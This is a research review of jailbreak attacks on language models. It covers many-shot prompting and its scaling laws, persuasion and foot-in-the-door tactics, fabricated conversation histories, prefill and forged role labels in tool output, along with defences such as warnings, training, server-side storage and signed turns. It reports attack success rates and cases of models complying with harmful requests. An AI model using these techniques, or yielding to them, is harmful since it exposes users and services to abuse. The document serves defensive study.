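| 1,024 | 77.9% | 60.7% | 24.3% | 3.9% |

Doubling C shifts every probability in the first column down one row. Halving α means the model needs 4,096 demonstrations instead of 64 to reach 37%. Setting K to 3 caps the probability at e⁻³, or about 5%. Anil and colleagues therefore argue that a lasting fix has to lower α or raise K. They saw no significant change in K during training.

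A higher C may still be enough protection for a service that limits prompt length. But the researchers also found that combining demonstrations with other attack methods can lower C again, so this protection is less secure than it looks.

### Examples as evidence about the speaker

A popular explanation of in-context learning is that the model behaves as if it were inferring what kind of text it is continuing. Its training data contains many kinds of speaker, and each example in the history is evidence about which kind is speaking. Refusal training makes a compliant speaker improbable at the start of a chat, but enough examples of compliance can overcome that low starting probability. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the speaker is compliant equal the starting odds multiplied by how many times more likely the examples are to come from a compliant speaker than from a refusing one.

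Suppose a model starts with odds of one to a million that the assistant in this conversation is the kind that answers harmful requests, and each demonstration doubles those odds (these numbers are again invented). After 15 demonstrations the probability is only 3%, so the model's behaviour still seems stable, but the probability rises to about 50% after 20 demonstrations and 97% after 25.

Real models move more slowly, because later demonstrations count for less than earlier ones. Bigelow and colleagues write the logarithm of the odds as

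ln(odds) = b + γ × n^(1−δ)

where b is the starting level, γ is the strength of the evidence and δ is a discount between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.5, the evidence grows with the square root of n, and the million-to-one model reaches even odds after about 400 demonstrations instead of 20. Training that makes the starting odds a thousand times worse pushes that to about 900. As with raising C, the training delays the flip without preventing it.

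Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, with up to 128 demonstrations of five personality traits, such as narcissism. The model's answers followed the predicted S-shaped curve. The researchers also pushed the model's internal activity towards or away from each trait, which just adds a constant to b in the formula. After fitting the formula at some push strengths, they could predict how many demonstrations would tip the model at others, with a correlation of 0.97 between predicted and actual tipping points. That is impressive, but the formula had already been fitted to the same trait in the same model. Developers would find it more useful if it could predict the tipping point of a new behaviour without first being fitted to that behaviour. The study also covers only small models and a choice between two options, and the formula fits the average of many runs better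 than single runs.

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) compared a Bayesian formula with the power law and two other curves. On seven instruction-tuned models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, all four fitted about equally well, with average errors between 16% and 17%. The Bayesian formula did better at forecasting. When the researchers fitted each curve to the first 5% of the data from small models trained on artificial text, the Bayesian formula's error on the rest was 4.9%, against 6.2% for the power law. They say they have not proved that language models are Bayesian.

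Their formula has separate terms for how probable a behaviour is initially and how well the model has learned it, so they could ask which of the two safety training changes. They compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. Tuning lowered the starting probability of unsafe behaviour, but with enough demonstrations that probability rose as high as in the untuned model. In the artificial-text models, heavier training eventually weakened what the model had learned, and larger models needed more of this training. Safety training may therefore only delay unsafe behaviour because models get so little of it compared with their original training, rather than because of a hard limit.

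Order is a problem for the strict version of the theory. Shuffling a set of examples that has no meaningful order wouldn't change an exact Bayesian's conclusion, but it can change a language model's. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) concludes that this rules out exact equivalence, although a model's predictions can stay close to Bayesian ones on average. The evidence-about-a-speaker account is therefore best treated as a good summary of average behaviour. It does not establish what happens inside the network, and the simplified averaging model also gives smooth, predictable curves without any beliefs about speakers.

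### Do demonstrations of refusal push the other way?

Examples of refusal can also make a model refuse more often, but the effect was small in one test. Anil and colleagues put 20 exchanges in which Claude 2.0 had refused harmful questions ahead of a prompt with 205 compliant demonstrations, and the attack success rate fell from 61% to 54%.

The Bayesian account predicts roughly this result, because if each refusal cancels one compliant demonstration, 185 of the 205 are left. A service could add more refusals, but it would need enough to match the length of every attack, which Anil and colleagues consider impractical.

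Demonstrations of refusal often add little protection against ordinary harmful requests. In *SoK* (2026), a comparison of jailbreak defences, they reduced attack success on Llama-3.1-8B from 2.5% to 2.0%. The model's refusals of harmless requests also fell, from 8.0% to 7.2%. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) uses optimization to find one safety demonstration that is far more effective than a typical refusal. The paper treats demonstrations as something like small training updates, which the right example can counteract. It acknowledges that this is an approximation, that the defence needs testing against attackers who adapt to it, and that the defence may not replace safety training where a developer needs stronger guarantees.

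A plain warning worked much better than 20 refusals. Anil and colleagues added text before and after the prompt to caution Claude 2.0 that somebody might be trying to trick it, and the attack's success rate at 205 demonstrations fell from 61% to 2%. Anthropic describes this result under the heading of classifying and modifying prompts, but the paper's test added the warnings without using a classifier to pick out suspicious prompts.

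The difference may arise because a warning changes what the demonstrations are evidence of. Two hundred compliant replies are strong evidence of how an assistant behaves if it wrote them, but almost no evidence if someone else made them up. Twenty refusals do not address whether the assistant wrote those replies.

The 2% figure comes from only one model, and Anil and colleagues left the warnings' effect on harmless requests for later work. A model that has just read two warnings about trickery might well refuse more harmless requests. The test also stopped at 205 demonstrations, so a success rate near zero up to that point could mean either that the warnings flattened the curve or that they only raised C by a lot.

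Some defences may weaken as the context gets longer. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) tested defences against four other jailbreaks while padding the context with additional text. Safety instructions in the system prompt worked well in short contexts, but in long ones the model did worse with them than without them. Defences that adjusted the model's internal activity at every token still worked in long contexts. The system prompt instructions were at the start of the context, whereas half of Anil and colleagues' warning was at the very end, which may be why the warning still worked after 205 demonstrations.

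### Training that flattens the curve

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) most directly challenge the pessimism about training in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 examples, a mixture of normal conversations and many-shot prompts in which the assistant breaks the pattern and behaves properly in its last reply. Half of the many-shot prompts used the model's real role labels, and half used improvised ones to represent what an attacker would use against a service that strips out the real ones.

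After 48 demonstrations of insults, the untrained model avoided insulting the user in only 3% to 4% of its replies, according to two judge models. After training, it did so in 97% to 100%. On three sets of harmful questions, appropriate replies rose from between 54% and 79% to between 96% and 99%. Removing the role labels was enough to protect the untrained model on the harmful questions, but the model still replied appropriately to only 27% to 46% of the insult prompts.

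Training also flattened the slope of the curve, reducing it to zero on several test sets. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that their result differs from the earlier one because they also trained on improvised labels. Prompt length may matter too, since a model can appear robust at the lengths it was trained on but fail on longer prompts. Ackerman and Panickssery's training prompts contained at least as many demonstrations as their test prompts, while Anil and colleagues trained on at most ten and tested on up to 30.

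On the set of harmful questions where some slope remained, Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the trained model would start to fail at around 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens. They couldn't test this because Llama's context holds only 8,192 tokens, but 32,000 is well within the range of the long-context models that Anthropic described in 2024. They also suspect that an 8-billion-parameter model resisted improvised labels partly because it couldn't make sense of them. Anil and colleagues found that their model learned such labels within a few exchanges. When they replaced "user" and "assistant" with "banana" and "orange", the model's internal representation of the two words came to resemble that of the real labels.

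The training did little damage to ordinary in-context learning. In one test, the model was given strings of ones and zeros, each followed by the same string written as "odds" and "evens", with no instructions, and it picked up the rule as well as it had before training. It also refused fewer harmless requests that sounded harmful. The main drawback was in style, as judges preferred the original model's replies in long, friendly conversations by more than two to one. A model can apparently keep learning tasks from examples while ignoring examples of misconduct, at least at the size and length tested, which weakens the argument that a shared mechanism makes the problem unfixable.

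When Ackerman and Panickssery adjusted a model's internal activity to mark who was speaking, small adjustments had no effect on the attack, and larger ones disrupted normal use of the context as well. This result doesn't conflict with *Constitutional adapters*, because the adjustments that worked there targeted refusal and a set of written principles.

### Current models

A reasoning model can use its chain of thought to notice what the demonstrations are for before it answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, had OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer under a variety of attacks. In many cases the attack success rate fell towards zero without any training against the attacks, but there were important exceptions.

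Public results on the newest models mostly don't measure the model's own resistance. In *For Research Purpose Only* (2026), prompts with 256 demonstrations scored 0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, but only because OpenAI's safety filters blocked them before they reached the model. That is good news for anyone running a service behind such filters, but it doesn't help people who run open models on their own hardware.

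OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, a later model, that new safety training made the model significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, "including across longer trajectories". This claim is about jailbreaks in general. To show that the power law no longer applies, a developer would have to turn off the filters, increase the number of demonstrations into the thousands, and publish the slope.

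## Does agreeing once make a model more likely to agree again?

Attackers write the demonstrations in a many-shot prompt, but in an ordinary chat the model's own replies can serve as examples too. Once a model has answered a borderline question, its history contains a real example of it complying.

Psychologists call a similar effect in people the foot-in-the-door technique. In the original 1966 experiment, researchers asked people for a small favour and, three days later, for permission to send a team to their home. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) summarises the results. Of the people who had done the favour, 52.8% agreed to the visit, compared with 22.2% of those who heard only the large request. The rate was 33.3% among people who had only agreed to the favour and 27.8% among those who had only become familiar with the researchers. These two groups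 show that doing the favour raised agreement more than earlier contact alone did. Tests on language models often lack such comparison groups.

### An easier request first

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this kind in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*. They asked three reasoning models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, for help making regulated substances. After piloting candidates from US government lists, they picked six substances that the models sometimes helped with and sometimes refused. They then wrote prompts for seven principles of persuasion, including authority, liking and scarcity, and paired each with a control prompt that left the principle out. They ran 500 conversations for each of the 252 combinations of model, substance, principle and prompt version, for a total of 126,000.

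A judge model rated each reply as no compliance (a refusal), partial compliance (naming ingredients but withholding details such as quantities or temperatures), or full compliance (a substantive method with those details). Its ratings correlated at about 0.73 with those of two human raters. Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, reports that the human check covered 70 conversations and that the headline rates count compliance "in some capacity". Part of any increase may therefore come from refusals that turned into incomplete answers.

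Overall, the principles raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Compliance rose in all 21 pairings of a model with a principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. Commitment, the researchers' name for the foot-in-the-door condition, had the largest effect, raising compliance from 47% to 83%. In this condition, the conversation history already contained an answer to an easier request about a related substance before the target request. An appeal to shared identity had the next largest effect, with compliance rising from 23% to 45%.

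The control prompts all asked for the same six substances, but compliance ranged from 19% to 57% depending on the neutral wording around the request. That 38-point range is slightly wider than the 36-point commitment effect, so small choices of wording clearly matter a great deal. Meincke and colleagues warn against treating their results as a ranking of the principles.

One earlier answer had a large effect here, while five demonstrations had none on Claude 2.0 in the many-shot tests, partly because the researchers chose substances near the models' tipping point between refusing and complying. Going from 47% to 83% multiplies the odds of compliance by about 5.5. The same multiplication would raise a 0.1% chance of compliance to only about 0.5%.

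That can't explain the preliminary study. In *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), the same group held 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model that doesn't reason before replying. They asked it either to insult the user or to help make a regulated drug, and the seven principles raised compliance overall from 33.3% to 72.0%. In the commitment condition, GPT-4o mini first produced a milder insult or answered a question about a harmless compound. It then complied with both target requests 100% of the time, up from 18.8% for the insult and 0.7% for the drug.

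The average effect was much smaller in the newer study, at 16 points instead of about 39. Reasoning may have reduced it, but the two studies also used different models, requests and scoring. Something other than reasoning can evidently shrink the effect, since compliance rose only from 23% to 33% in a pilot with GPT-4o, which is larger than GPT-4o mini but also doesn't reason before answering. The pilot figures exclude cases where compliance stayed at 0% or 100%.

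The reasoning models sometimes identified a persuasion attempt, such as flattery, in their chain of thought. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that models comply far less often when they detect a tactic. Asking an easier question before a harder one is less conspicuous than flattery or a false deadline, because a student working through a textbook would ask questions in the same order.

### What the first answer contributes

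An earlier answer could raise compliance by providing information useful for the next answer, by establishing a topic, such as chemistry coursework, that makes the next request look ordinary, or by giving the model an example of answering this kind of question. The model could also have learned from human text that people try to stay consistent with what they have already agreed to, which is the explanation behind the word "commitment".

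The experiment by Meincke and colleagues can't separate these explanations. Its control for commitment was the request alone, so the earlier exchange added the information, the topic, the pattern and the agreement all at once. It is also unclear whether the model wrote the earlier answers itself. Jordan (2026) describes them as scripted in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*. If they were, "commitment" would be a doubtful name for the cause.

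Jordan's own experiment included one of the missing controls and kept each model's real first reply in the history. The final request asked for a single negative opinion about a type of institution, such as which airline has the worst safety culture. Jordan tested 60 such requests on nine models, ten times in each of three conditions. In the first, the request came on its own. In the second, it followed a harmless factual question on the same subject, which the model answered. In the third, it followed an exaggerated version of the same request, which the model nearly always declined. A reply counted as compliance only if two judge models from other companies agreed.

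| Model | Asked directly | After answering a harmless question | After the exaggerated request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
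| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |

When the models first answered a harmless question, compliance fell in all nine, by 17.8 points on average. The nine include all three models that Meincke and colleagues tested. A shared topic and a co-operative first exchange are therefore not enough to produce the commitment effect, at least with requests like these. A sober factual answer may even make a snap judgement about an airline seem out of place, though Jordan did not test that idea.

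This leaves information, pattern and consistency as possible causes. To isolate consistency, a researcher could paste the easier answer into the user's message, so that the model has the same information but hasn't agreed to anything. If compliance rose just as much, the model's own agreement would not be the cause. To measure the effect of a pattern of compliance without useful information, the researcher could have the model answer an unrelated borderline request first.

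Jordan's last column is also evidence against a simple rule that models repeat their previous decision. Every model complied more after the exaggerated request than after a question it had answered. Compared with asking directly, making the exaggerated request first significantly raised compliance in four Claude models and significantly lowered it in Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Jordan suggests that a model keeps following the policy it stated when it refused. A model that has declined to rank every airline and call the ranking objective can still offer one opinion without contradicting itself. But if it has refused to write a set of instructions, the refusal also covers a shorter set. In line with this, Opus 5 lost 13.3 points when Jordan repeated the test with requests that mostly asked for usable content, such as instructions or code. Jordan infers the explanation from behaviour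 alone, and the 60 requests share one template and were chosen because Opus 5 had sometimes refused them on public benchmarks. Still, the explanation fits a result that "agreement breeds agreement" can't explain.

### A test that found no effect

An informal experiment on eight models, published online in 2026, looked for a commitment effect on fabrication and found none. A system prompt forbade the models to refuse questions about invented places, and the researcher counted how often they resisted making something up. With 637 answers in each condition, they resisted 53.7% of the time when the question came first and 54.3% when it followed three factual questions that they had answered correctly.

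The researcher's explanation is that the system prompt had already pushed the models as far as they would go. But the models still resisted more than half the time, so there was plenty of room for a further effect. The write-up also overstates the study's statistical power, putting the chance of detecting a 5-point effect at about 80%. If the answers are treated as independent, that chance is only about 43%, even before correcting for multiple comparisons, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −5 to +6 points. The result therefore rules out an effect close to the 36 points in the commitment condition, but not a small one.

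The more serious problem is that the models hadn't agreed to anything questionable. Naming a real capital city involves no fabrication, so the first three turns are more like Jordan's harmless questions than an easier version of the target request. A closer test would first get the model to invent something minor.

The earlier answers mattered in other versions of the experiment. When the first three questions were about real geography, to match the invented place that followed, resistance rose to 72.2%. In a smaller test with invented drugs, three questions about real drugs lowered resistance from 70.5% to 42.2%, although the two scoring methods agreed little better than chance there. One speculative explanation is that correct answers about real places may show a model what a real place looks like, while correct answers about real drugs may lead it to answer as an expert who always knows.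 An average close to zero could easily hide effects in opposite directions.

### Does behaviour persist from turn to turn?

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, measured how much a model's behaviour persists over longer conversations. They gave three open models (8 to 20 billion parameters) sequences of questions from existing datasets and left each model's answers in the history. They then recorded whether each reply showed the behaviour being tested: refusal, hallucination (giving a false answer) or sycophancy (going along with an answer the user suggests).

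They treated each conversation as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. For refusal there are two states, and the measure of persistence is a sum of two probabilities:

S = P(refuse | just refused) + P(comply | just complied)

If the history made no difference, a model that refuses a share p of requests would refuse that share whether it had just refused or complied. The two terms would then be p and 1 − p, and S would equal 1. On SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that models should mostly refuse, the terms averaged 0.90 and 0.67, so S was 1.57. A refusal followed 90% of refusals but only 33% of compliant replies, a gap of 57 points. In a Markov chain, this gap is multiplied by 0.57 with each further turn, leaving about 32 points after two turns and 19 after three.

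A second refusal dataset gave 1.59, the two sycophancy tests gave 1.33 and 1.14, and the two hallucination tests gave 1.13 and 1.12. Simhi and colleagues conclude that refusal persists most strongly.

However, the researchers placed similar questions next to each other. Two similar questions about weapons are both likely to get refusals even if the model ignores its history, and this alone would push S above 1. When the researchers shuffled the questions, persistence largely disappeared. They take this to mean that history loses its influence when the topic keeps changing, but the same result would appear if most of the original persistence came from the similarity of the questions.

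A further test on one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, deals with this problem by comparing replies to the same question after different earlier behaviour. S fell to about 1.17 and 1.05 for refusal, or gaps of 17 and 5 points instead of 57 and 59. For sycophancy it was about 1.20 and 1.13. The main figures average three models, so some of the drop may be specific to Llama. But once the question is fixed, refusal seems to persist only modestly, and no more than sycophancy does.

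Simhi and colleagues also recorded each model's hidden state, a long list of numbers it computes on the way to its output, at the first token of each reply. They averaged the hidden states separately for replies with and without a behaviour, then measured the angle between the two averages. Depending on the model and dataset, the angle was between 34 and 67 degrees for refusal and between 6 and 14 degrees for hallucination. Across all 18 combinations of model and dataset, larger angles went with higher values of S (correlation 0.78). When a model switched behaviour, its hidden state rotated on average only about 77% of the way from one side to the other.

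The paper describes this as a geometric trap that confines the model to its earlier behaviour. That is hard to accept as a causal explanation, because when the conversations were shuffled, the angles stayed about as large while the persistence mostly vanished. A wide angle shows that a model represents refusing and complying very differently, but not that it has trouble switching between them.

The researchers also ran the hallucination and sycophancy tests on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. S ranged from 0.99 to 1.40 and was highest for agreeing with a user whose suggested answer was correct. They didn't test refusal in these models because the providers' filters would have interfered.

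### Editing one reply and replaying the rest

Changing an earlier reply and rerunning the conversation gives more direct evidence of cause and effect. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, did this with tasks that have measurable results, such as writing code, querying a database or solving a mathematics problem. They gave five models each task once as a complete instruction and once in pieces over several turns. All five scored lower when the instruction came in pieces, with average drops ranging from 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.224 for Qwen3-14B on a scale from 0 to 1.

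To test whether the models' own replies contributed to this, Li and colleagues took the finished conversations, replaced every assistant reply before the last one with the word "Acknowledged", and had the same model write its final answer again. They kept every user message. Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577. On a subset of 264 conversations, filler that matched the original replies in length gave almost the same gain as the single word (0.068 against 0.069), so the shorter history was not the reason for the improvement.

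The average change is small because large gains and losses partly cancel out. On tasks with a right or wrong result, the edit turned 303 of 595 failures into successes but also 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required calling software functions and fell by 0.133 on coding tasks, where the earlier replies may have contained work worth keeping.

The researchers then edited one reply at a time, a method they call Turn Surgery. They replaced the chosen reply with the placeholder, left everything before it unchanged, and had the model write new replies to the recorded user messages from that point on. They applied this to 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than with the complete instruction. In 63.7% of them, at least one edit improved the final score. On average, editing improved the score at 31.5% of the positions in a conversation, left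 it unchanged at 57.6% and lowered it at 10.8%. The edited reply's distance from the end made almost no difference.

The 63.7% figure probably overstates the effect of the edits. Li and colleagues had selected conversations that went badly, so some would improve on any second attempt, and a conversation with six editable replies gets six attempts. Even with randomness minimized, rerunning the same edit produced a different kind of result in 17 of 60 cases. The researchers therefore ran a control on 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, comparing each edited replay with one that kept the original reply. The edits still improved the score by 0.085 on average (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.154). So a single earlier reply can change the final result, but by less than the uncontrolled average of 0.148 across the five models.

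These experiments measure task success, so they don't show whether an earlier agreement makes a later one more likely, but the method is well suited to testing that. A researcher could take conversations in which a model answered an easier request and then the target request, replace the first answer with the placeholder, and replay the target request. Keeping the user's messages would keep the topic the same. The researcher would again need to replay the unedited conversations for comparison, since a borderline request can get a different reply each time.

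### Gradual escalation

In gradual escalation, a user starts with harmless requests and moves towards a harmful one over many turns, while the model's own answers build up in the conversation. Jordan cites papers from 2024 and 2025 that report average success rates of 84% to 94% for this kind of attack. Newer models can also give in. Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues (2026) found that frontier models that refuse a direct request for an essay promoting, for example, Holocaust denial may write it by the end of a five-turn conversation in which another model keeps pressing them.

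Success over several turns isn't by itself evidence of a commitment effect. The simulated user in that study applied pressure, such as saying that other AI systems handle such requests, and this can work on a model that hasn't agreed to anything. More turns also mean more attempts. If a model had a 10% chance of complying each time, regardless of its history, its chance of complying at least once in five attempts would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. To measure the effect of the earlier answers, a study would have to make the same final request in fresh conversations, with the same number of attempts.

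Evidence that an early refusal protects the rest of a conversation calls for similar caution. In one set of multi-turn attacks that Jordan cites, 54.7% succeeded, but only 6.6% did when the model's first reply was a refusal. The refusal may have helped, but the requests a model refuses immediately are also likely to be ones it would refuse later anyway. Jordan's experiment avoids this problem by using the same final request in every condition. An earlier refusal on an unrelated subject significantly lowered compliance in five models but raised it by 16.8 points in Claude Opus 5.

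## Can a service guarantee that the history is genuine?

A model's earlier replies can affect its later ones. If a service accepts the conversation history from the client, the client can fabricate an earlier reply in which the assistant agrees to something.

Russinovich and Salem tested this in *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think* (March 2025) by giving 18 models a fabricated history in which the assistant seemed ready to help with a restricted request. They ran five independent trials of each of 11 requests, each from a different category of sensitive content. They counted a request as a success if any trial produced the restricted content, and they checked every output by hand. Most models complied with most requests, usually on the first trial. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, complied with 6 of the 11, and o3-mini complied with 8. Two Llama 3.1 models complied with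 all 11, while two Llama 2 models complied with none.

Counting the best of five trials makes a model look less safe than it typically is, but this probably changed little here, because most successes came on the first trial. A bigger problem is that Russinovich and Salem don't report how often the models carried out the same requests without the fabricated history. Some requests were mild, such as a rant full of swear words about inflation, and some models might have written that anyway.

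Wei and colleagues did make such a comparison, but they tested whether models agreed with stereotypes about various groups, not whether they gave dangerous instructions. Vicuna, an open model built on Llama 2, agreed 7% of the time with no history and 69% after two invented turns in which the assistant had agreed with statements on the same topic. Their work also suggests that Llama 2 is vulnerable despite its clean record. When they combined a false history with other attack methods, up to 97% of Llama 2's replies to harmful questions contained no standard refusal phrase. That measure overstates the harm, since a reply can contain no refusal and still be useless.

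All these models are now old, but the exposure extends beyond developers with API access. A shop's website may use a chat plugin that has the visitor's browser send the history. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, 2026) cites a study by Kaya and colleagues of 17 third-party chatbot plugins, which served more than 10,000 websites. Eight of the plugins sent the history with no protection against changes, and forged histories made injected instructions three to eight times as successful.

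### False history inside one message

Even if the client no longer supplies the history, a person can type a false one into the message box, and the model may mistake it for real turns. In Wei and colleagues' tests on eight models, false history in one format passed as real 62% to 99% of the time, though the format was native to only one of the models. When the researchers planted false agreement from the model but blanked out the format's markers, it had a notable effect on only one model, so in the others the markers mattered more than the words between them.

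The same weakness affects text that arrives through tools. Giovanny and colleagues cite 2026 tests by Chang and colleagues in AgentDojo, the simulated office environment. In those tests, forged role labels in tool output raised attack success from about 5% to 32%.

Protecting the record can't stop a person from writing false turns inside a message. The person really did send that message, so the service will store or sign it correctly, and the false turns will appear in every later request. If screening for reserved markers fails, the defence depends on whether the model can tell that one person wrote the whole message.

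### Keeping the history on the server

The most direct way to prevent fabricated turns is for the service to keep the history itself. The client opens a conversation, receives an identifier, and from then on sends only that identifier and the new message. The service checks that the conversation belongs to this account, loads the stored turns, adds the message with a user label, runs the model, and stores the reply. Because the client never supplies an assistant turn, it cannot invent one.

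A service that holds the record can also track how each piece of text arrived and base permissions on that. For example, since October 2026, the tool for fetching web pages in Anthropic's hosted agent service has opened only addresses that already appeared in an accepted source in the session, such as a user's message or a search result. An address that appears only in Claude's own output doesn't count. This reduces the risk that an agent leaks data by visiting an address that somebody has tricked it into writing. The rule would offer little protection if the client could rewrite the record and add the address to an old user message.

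Storage costs money, and Russinovich and Salem doubt that keeping every chat for every user is practical. Some customers also don't want a provider to retain their data. Anthropic's message threads, the beta feature that stores conversations on its servers, expire five minutes after their last request, and Anthropic deletes them within an hour of their last use. If the user returns after a thread has expired, the developer's program has to supply the history again from its own copy. Anthropic presents threads as a way to send smaller requests and get faster replies, and they suit that purpose better than proving where a history came from.

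Threads, like OpenAI's storage, are optional. If a service accepts complete histories from clients, an attacker can bypass storage and send a fake one. Storage guarantees that the history is genuine only if the service requires clients to use it and refuses to import assistant turns they supply.

### Signing each turn

Signatures let the client keep the history while the service keeps only a secret key. Russinovich and Salem recommend this as the more scalable remedy. They don't give a design, but a simple one needs only a function that turns a key and some text into a short tag, called a message authentication code. Nobody can compute the right tag without the key, and changing one letter of the text produces an unrelated tag.

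The service gives turn number i the tag

tagᵢ = F(key; roleᵢ, textᵢ, tagᵢ₋₁)

with a fixed starting value in place of the previous tag for turn 1. It returns the tags to the client, which sends them back with the history. When a request arrives, the service works through the turns in order, recomputes each tag from the one it has just recomputed, and compares the results with the tags that the client sent. If they all match, it adds the new user message, runs the model, and returns the reply with tags for the two new turns.

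Suppose a conversation has four turns, and the client changes the model's refusal in turn 2 to an agreement. The tags below are invented, and real ones are much longer so that nobody can guess them.

| Turn | Role | Tag the client sends | Tag the service recomputes | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User | 7c1e | 7c1e | Yes |
| 2 | Assistant (text altered) | a904 | 35fb | No |
| 3 | User | 0d6b | e812 | No |
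| 4 | Assistant | 51ca | 9f70 | No |

Turn 2 fails because its text has changed. Turns 3 and 4 still have their original text, but each one's tag depends on the tag before it, so they fail too. The client can't repair the chain without the key. Inserting a turn, removing one from the middle or swapping two also breaks the chain.

The tag has to cover the role because otherwise a user could type "Yes, I'll help with that", get a valid tag for it, and then relabel the turn as the assistant's. It also has to cover the account. Otherwise, someone could coax a model into a long, compliant conversation and publish the transcript with its tags, which would be valid for anyone who loaded the file. If every tag includes the account's identifier, then when another account sends the same history, the recomputed tags differ from the published ones from turn 1 onwards.

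The system prompt and the list of tools belong in the first tag for a similar reason. A model might agree to "do the usual" when the system prompt describes a cookery assistant. If the client could swap that prompt, the same genuine reply would become an agreement to do something else.

Unlike server storage, a chain of tags doesn't prevent the client from removing turns from the end. The remaining tags are still valid because the service issued every one of them, so the client can go back to an earlier point and continue from there any number of times.

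The computation adds little delay. Giovanny and colleagues cite measurements from other researchers in which checking stored state made requests 2% to 4% slower, and signing a change took a median of less than five milliseconds. The larger problem is that the service would have to refuse developer-written demonstrations and turns carried over from other providers' models, because they would have no valid tags. If the service signed them on request, a signature would no longer show that the model wrote the turn. It could instead accept them with a label marking them as the developer's work, but this would help only if the label changed how the model used them.

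### What an integrity check can prove

A service can also store a digest, a short fingerprint of the whole history, and leave the full text with the client. It computes a new digest after each turn, and at the next request it checks that the client's copy gives the same result. A 32-byte digest is enough for a conversation of any length. Because the service stores the latest digest, it can also detect turns missing from the end, which a chain of tags can't do alone.

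Giovanny and colleagues tried to prove what checks like this can catch. They divide attacks by whether the attacker needs to change the stored history, outside content such as retrieved documents, or the current prompt. Their coverage theorem, from November 2026, states that a digest check blocks every single-step attack on the stored history and that a provenance check blocks every single-step attack through outside content. They argue informally that no outside check can detect malicious instructions in the current prompt without also flagging legitimate ones.

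The part about stored history holds up. With a good digest function, nobody can find a different text with the same digest, so the check will detect any edit. The check doesn't involve the model, so the result is the same for every model. In the paper's experiments, it caught all 126 changes made to each model's history, with no false alarms. Any correctly programmed digest would almost certainly do the same, so these experiments test the software more than the idea.

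The guarantee also depends on two assumptions. The first, which the paper states, is that attackers cannot write to the place where the service keeps its digests. The second is that the service has an earlier digest to compare with. It has none when a client's first request already contains a finished conversation, so the service must refuse any history it has no record of.

The rest of the theorem is weaker. All single-step attacks fall into one of the three groups, but only because the paper defines the system as having those three parts. For outside content, the theorem is broader than its proof. The proof covers content with a missing or visibly false provenance record, and the researchers concede that content from a compromised source with proper records gets through. An attacker can also split a false claim into several pieces, each harmless on its own and with a valid record, and no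 check on individual pieces will catch it. Giovanny and colleagues cite a study in which this kind of attack on an agent's memory succeeded 75% of the time.

A digest or signature shows only that the text is what the service stored. If the service stored something false, that text will pass the check at every later turn. This is the subject of a short lemma titled "Integrity is not truth".

### The end of prefill

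Prefill is the easiest kind of client-written text for a service to recognise, because it comes at the end of the history as an unfinished assistant turn. Anthropic first stopped accepting prefill with Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026.

The change stops clients from choosing the first words of a reply, where many refusals begin. It also stops them from bypassing the model's reasoning. On the older Claude models, a request that includes a prefill turns thinking off for that reply, and the model just continues the client's words.

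Developers used prefill for ordinary purposes, such as fixing the format of an answer. In Anthropic's example, a prefill makes Claude Opus 4.5 answer a multiple-choice question with only one letter. The suggested replacement is an instruction in the system prompt. On Claude Opus 5.5, the instruction produces the same letter but uses 32 output tokens, because the model thinks before it answers. The instruction doesn't guarantee the format, so Anthropic advises developers to check the reply in their own code.

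Removing prefill does not prevent fabricated turns elsewhere in the history. In Russinovich and Salem's tests, a user message came after the false agreement, so a service could ban prefill and still accept the same history.

### What Anthropic's prefix check covers

Anthropic verifies one part of the history, the thinking blocks. A thinking block is an encrypted record of the model's reasoning that the API returns and the client sends back with later requests. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, each block has a signature that the API uses to verify that Claude generated it. The API rebuilds the reasoning from the encrypted copy. By default, newer models return the block with its readable text field empty, and the API ignores anything a client writes there. A client therefore can't pass off its own words as Claude's hidden reasoning, but it can still write invented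 reasoning into the visible text of an assistant turn.

Since September 2026, some models have also had a prefix check, which tests whether anything before a thinking block has changed. Anthropic's help article *Preserved thinking* states that the check is meant to prevent distillation, which is training another model on Claude's output without permission. Thinking blocks were encrypted to hide the reasoning, but a user could edit the conversation before a block to get Claude to decrypt the reasoning and print it. Any protection against fabricated turns is a side effect.

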